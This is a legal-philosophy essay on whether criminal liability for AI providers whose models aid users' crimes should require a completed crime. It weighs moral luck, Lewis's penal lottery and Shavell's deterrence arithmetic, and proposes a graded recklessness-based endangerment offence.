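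*Harm Matters* (2017) argues that the retributive reason for punishment does not apply to an attempt that causes no harm. But its mixed theory of sentencing also recognises other reasons to punish, such as preventing crime, so it could still allow a lighter punishment for dangerous conduct that hurts nobody.

*'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles* (Duff and Marshall, 2014) distinguishes two principles for deciding what the state may punish. The first allows it to punish conduct that wrongfully causes or risks harm, and the second allows it to punish any conduct if doing so efficiently prevents harm. Only the first protects a careful provider, because under the second a state could punish a company that had done nothing wrong in order to frighten its competitors into being more careful.

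### The user's free choice

Andrew von Hirsch objects to blaming people for what others freely choose, based on a requirement he calls fair imputation in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996). Under this requirement, even when a risk of harm could justify a criminal law, it must also be fair to hold the particular person responsible, for example because they endorsed or supported the other person's choice.

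Without such a limit, the state could punish people for lawful behaviour that happens to influence criminals. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* discusses laws against passive begging. Their supporters claim that beggars make a street look unpoliced and so attract serious offenders. On this reasoning, the state would punish beggars for crimes that other people decide to commit.

A provider is more involved than a beggar because its model may do part of the criminal's work and because the provider can design the model to refuse. Yet a company that trains its model to refuse and bans offenders has hardly endorsed their choices. The managers in case E fall somewhere in between because they did not approve of any crime but knowingly left the help available.

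Even if von Hirsch is right, his argument does not support a crime requirement. A user who poisons a colleague in case A chooses freely, and so does a user who abandons the plan. If that freedom makes it unfair to blame the provider when the plan is abandoned, it also makes it unfair after the murder. The argument supports a rule about the provider's own fault or involvement, which could apply whether or not anyone commits a crime.

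### A limit on prosecutors

Courts have long experience of establishing whether a crime occurred, while "danger" and "reasonable safeguards" are matters of degree. Vague offences give officials power over people who have done little wrong. Gardner's review of Husak's *Overcriminalization* describes Husak's concerns that prosecutors can use easily proved fallback charges to push defendants into plea bargains, and that people who think of themselves as law-abiding come to depend on official restraint.

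Requiring a completed crime might not direct prosecutions at the most careless companies. Suppose a small, careless provider's model contributes to an average of 10 crimes a year. A more careful competitor has one-fifth as many crimes per user but ten times as many users, so its average is 20. If prosecutors can prove one crime in 100, the careless provider has about a 10% chance of facing a proved crime in any year, and the careful one about an 18% chance. The requirement does limit the number of prosecutions, which has some value, but it leaves the careful provider more exposed because it has more users.

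Even if prosecutors must prove that a crime occurred, they still have to prove the provider's fault, and the law on fault may be just as vague as it was without that requirement. In China, courts often convicted card sellers on weak evidence that they knew about the fraud, even though the fraud was clear. A legally specified safety test could be a clearer limit than a completed crime, because a company can run the test before releasing a model but can't find out in advance whether a user will kill someone.

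### Useful models that nobody releases

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights for free. Publication would be worth $50 million to the public and $1 million in reputation to the developer, and the expected harm from misuse is $10 million. Society would gain $41 million overall. But if the developer had to pay for the expected harm, it would lose $9 million and would probably not publish the weights.

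Requiring a completed crime would not prevent this result, which supporters of the requirement worry about, if prosecutors could prove every crime. The developer would still pay $10 million on average. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, shows that strict liability for actual harm and for expected harm lead to the same decisions when enforcement is certain. He adds in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003) that people who dislike risk are better off paying for the expected harm, because they know the cost in advance. A developer that can't recall its published weights might well prefer that to years of uncertainty about what users will do.

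Prosecutors can prove few crimes in practice, so requiring proof of a completed crime would discourage fewer releases. But it would make punishment unlikely for careless developers as well as careful ones. A fault requirement is more selective. Under it, the developer in the example pays nothing if the court counts the public's $50 million when deciding whether the release was reasonable. Shavell notes that even a very large penalty for undesirable conduct does not discourage desirable conduct if courts can tell the two apart.

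### Two providers and one stranger

Suppose two providers read the same test results and release equally dangerous models on the same day. A user of the first model poisons a colleague, while a user of the second plans to poison a colleague who moves abroad before the user can act. If liability requires a completed crime, only the first provider can be guilty.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this kind of case famous in two essays, both called "Moral Luck". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) bases the objection on what it calls the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally judged only for what is within their control. In its example, two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. The principle implies that the drivers are equally blameworthy, yet most people put more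 blame on the driver who hits the child.

Williams used the term "agent-regret" for the distress people feel about what they have caused, such as that of a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may be horrified, but the driver has a different feeling because he did it. Williams thought this reaction was reasonable, and that a morality concerned only with what people can control would fail to explain it.

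Nagel showed that the Control Principle, which holds that people can be blamed only for what they control, would rule out much ordinary blame. People don't control their upbringing, their temperament or the temptations they meet. A provider's managers may be careless partly because a competitor's launch put them under pressure that managers elsewhere never faced. If legal blame could not depend on luck at all, hardly anyone could be blamed for anything.

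The complaint about the two providers does not depend on such a sweeping principle. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis points out that temptation can lead two people who started out alike to develop different characters and act differently. But whether a shot hits or misses does not affect the shooter's character or actions. The two providers differ only in what happened after they acted, so the law can treat them alike without trying to correct every other kind of luck.

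### Lewis's penal lottery

Lewis imagines that Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and is executed for murder, while Dum misses and serves a short prison sentence. Lewis rejects the usual justifications for this difference. One is that success shows greater determination, but a half-hearted killer can hit while a determined one misses. Even if successful killers were more determined on average, that wouldn't justify punishing them more, just as it would be unjust to sentence people by age if older offenders were on average more determined.

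Lewis then proposes his own justification. He imagines a law that sentences everyone who attempts murder to a lottery, with a chance of execution equal to the risk that the offender imposed on the victim. An offender who created an 80% risk of death would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean death. Lewis then changes the procedure step by step. Officials could draw the straws before the trial. They could replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, so that the offender is executed if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, they could use the original crime as the draw.

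This last version is the present law. Dee loses the lottery because his victim dies, and Dum wins it. On this view, both receive the same punishment, exposure to a risk. Lewis found no decisive objection to the lottery but still doubted that it was just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

A crime requirement for providers would be harder to defend than Lewis's lottery. Dum, whose attempt fails, still goes to prison for a while, so his trial condemns what he did. A provider whose release led to no proven crime would receive no punishment and probably no trial. The provider's chance of punishment would also be far lower than the risk it created. If a release creates an 80% risk of a death and prosecutors can prove one such death in 100, the provider faces only a 0.8% chance of punishment. It could reduce that chance further by keeping fewer logs, whereas Dee can't tamper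 with the straws.

### Does causing harm make someone guiltier?

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends the ordinary view that Dee deserves more punishment than Dum. His favourite argument starts from the fact that people feel guiltier when they cause a harm than when they merely risk it. He concludes that they feel this way because they really are guiltier. The managers in case E would surely feel much worse if they learned that a user had poisoned a child with their model's help.

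Gardner (2012), in *Wrongdoing by Results*, agrees with Moore that results matter morally but thinks Moore's argument from guilt is circular. The extra guilt people feel when they cause harm is evidence that they are more blameworthy only if the guilt is appropriate, and it is appropriate only if causing harm makes them more blameworthy, which is what Moore set out to prove. People can also have feelings they know are unjustified.

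Gardner argues that results matter because, without a moral reason to achieve a result, there would normally be no reason to try to achieve it. A provider should try to prevent poisonings because poisonings are bad, so it would be strange if only its effort mattered morally. This argument is more persuasive than the appeal to guilt, but it does not settle how much a result should add to a sentence. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, denies that causing harm affects what a criminal deserves at all.

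Even if Moore is right, his argument does not justify requiring a completed crime. He holds that people who cause harm are more blameworthy than people who unreasonably risk it, which implies that the second group is blameworthy too. His theory would support a higher penalty for a provider whose user killed someone, but it gives no reason to exempt from liability a provider that took the same risk but whose user harmed no one.

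### The deterrence calculation

A penalty deters a calculating company if its expected cost exceeds what the company gains by breaking the law. When offenders often escape punishment, Shavell's solution is to set the penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of punishment.

Suppose a careless release causes expected harm of $10 million, and prosecutors can prove a crime after only one such release in 100. To deter as much as a certain $10 million payment would, the penalty must be $1 billion ($10 million ÷ 0.01). A company with assets of $200 million can't pay that, so its expected loss is at most $2 million (0.01 × $200 million). If proper safeguards would cost $5 million, the company saves at least $3 million on average by skipping them, even though they would have prevented $10 million in expected harm.

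*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that can't pay for all the harm they cause. A penalty for the dangerous release itself can reduce this problem, because prosecutors don't have to wait for a crime and trace it to the model. If investigators discovered half of all careless releases, a $20 million penalty, which the company in the example could pay, would have the same expected cost as a $1 billion penalty that depends on proving a crime.

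The largest providers could pay $1 billion, but a court might refuse to order it because the fine would seem unfair. In Shavell's example, a $200 fine may be needed to deter littering if the police catch few litterers, even though most people would consider $10 or $20 fair. The objection would be much stronger if a judge fined a company $1 billion after one proved fraud of $50,000.

The same reasoning supports punishing attempts. Shavell (1990) argues in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* that a court with full information could punish an attempt as severely as a completed crime. Police often discover attempts while investigating other crimes, so punishing attempts increases an offender's chance of punishment with little extra effort. Similarly, a prosecutor investigating one user's fraud might find test results showing that the provider had exposed many other people to danger.

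Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing whether to act before harm occurs or after: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it would escape a lawsuit, and how much the system costs to run. Two of these favour waiting for harm, since providers usually know more about their models than officials do, and officials save money if they investigate only after something goes wrong. The other two favour acting earlier, because no company could pay for the harm an epidemic would cause, and a provider will often escape a lawsuit when nobody can trace the user's crime.

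### The cost of punishing safe releases

A court that punishes conduct for being dangerous has to estimate the probability of a harm that may never have happened, and it will sometimes be wrong. According to Rasmusen (1995), the harms of false convictions include the suffering of innocent defendants, the fear of people who might be convicted next, and the loss of useful activities that people avoid because of that fear.

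Suppose developers plan to release 100 models in a year, 5 of them dangerous and 95 safe. Each dangerous model would cause $10 million of expected harm, and each safe one would bring the public $20 million of benefit. The law relies on a test that fails 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Developers abandon every model that fails.

On average, the law stops 4.5 dangerous releases, which prevents $45 million of harm, and 9.5 safe releases, which costs the public $190 million. More than two-thirds of the models it stops are safe, although the test sounds fairly accurate. For the law to break even, the test could fail no more than about 2.4% of safe models.

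If each dangerous release carried $1 billion of expected harm, the same test would prevent $4.5 billion of harm for the same $190 million. This is a strong reason to limit an endangerment offence to very serious harms. It is also a reason to leave less serious harms to regulators, whose mistakes cost less because they can often order a repair instead of stopping a release.

Because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a criminal court would find fewer innocent companies guilty than this test would, but it would also miss more dangerous releases. Developers who expect the court to make mistakes might abandon models that would never have led to a charge.

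### What should replace the crime requirement?

A legislature that drops the requirement of a completed crime could still limit providers' liability by requiring proof of greater fault, covering only a short list of grave harms, or allowing a defence for providers that had reasonable safeguards in place.

If the law required purpose, it would almost never apply to an ordinary provider, so dropping the crime requirement would achieve little. Recklessness is a better choice because the prosecutor would have to prove that particular managers recognised a serious risk and took it without a good enough reason. A company that tested honestly and misread an ambiguous result would not be guilty. But managers could avoid learning about the risk by not testing. A separate duty to test, with civil penalties for ignoring it, would remove much of the incentive to do this.

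The case for dropping the requirement of a completed crime is stronger if the change covers only a short list of harms, such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks that disable essential services. Waiting for a crime is most dangerous when the harm is rare and enormous. If a provider's negligence contributes to thousands of petty frauds, investigators will eventually find some they can prove. If it contributes to an epidemic, the first provable crime may be the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent. However, legislatures tend to add to such lists after each scandal, and each less serious harm they add would weaken the case for punishing providers without proof that a crime occurred.

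A defence for reasonable safeguards partly duplicates the recklessness requirement, because under the Model Penal Code's definition the prosecutor already has to prove that the risk was unjustifiable. The defence could still help smaller developers if the law specified which safeguards are enough for each kind of model. It is fair to make the provider produce some evidence of its safeguards, because it holds the records. The prosecutor should then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Otherwise a court could convict a provider when the evidence on the defence was evenly balanced.

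Recklessness and the list of harms therefore seem essential. The defence is useful mainly for giving notice, and it should not protect managers who know that the listed measures have failed.

### A graded offence

A legislature could make recklessly creating a grave danger an offence without requiring proof of a completed crime, and increase the penalty if the prosecutor proves that the danger led to one. Traffic law already works this way in England, where dangerous driving carries up to two years in prison and causing death by dangerous driving carries up to a life sentence. Article 437 of Italy's Criminal Code takes the same approach to workplace safety. Deliberately omitting safety equipment carries six months to five years in prison, or three to ten years if a disaster or accident results.

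For the company in the deterrence example, the law could set a fine of $19 million for the dangerous release and add $50 million if the prosecutor proved a resulting crime. With a 50% chance of the first fine and a 1% chance of the second, the expected penalty is 0.5 × $19 million + 0.01 × $50 million = $10 million. This matches the expected harm, and the company could afford both fines. It would pay $69 million if a crime were proved, while an equally careless company fined only for the release would pay $19 million. If the penalty depended entirely on a proved crime, the first company would owe $1 billion and the second would owe nothing.

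Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a more general reason to combine the two approaches. Regulators don't know enough to set perfect safety rules, and liability for harm is too weak when companies avoid being sued or can't pay, so using both is generally better than relying on either alone. His model concerns regulation and civil liability, but the same weaknesses affect a criminal offence.

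The penalty for the graded offence would still depend partly on luck, so Lewis's doubt applies to the extra $50 million. Moore would say that the unlucky company deserves the increase. A practical argument for it is that a completed crime sometimes shows that the danger was greater than the tests suggested. But if experts have already proved that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, one user's success adds little to what the court knows about the danger. A legislature that is unsure whether Moore is right should therefore keep the increase modest.

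The increased penalty should require proof of a particular crime, though not a user's conviction or name. Statistical proof that some user must have offended should not be enough, because the basic offence already covers that danger. The crime must also result from the danger the managers recklessly created. If they ignored evidence that the model would help with biological weapons and a user commits a small insurance fraud, the fraud should not affect the penalty.

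A penalty that rises with each proved crime would give providers another reason not to keep logs, since the logs may contain the proof. The law could offset this by requiring large hosted services to keep certain records, and by reducing or waiving the increase for a provider that promptly reports the crime and repairs the safeguard. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such records, so prosecutors could seldom prove the aggravated offence against it. They could still charge the basic offence, which depends on what the developer knew when it released the model.
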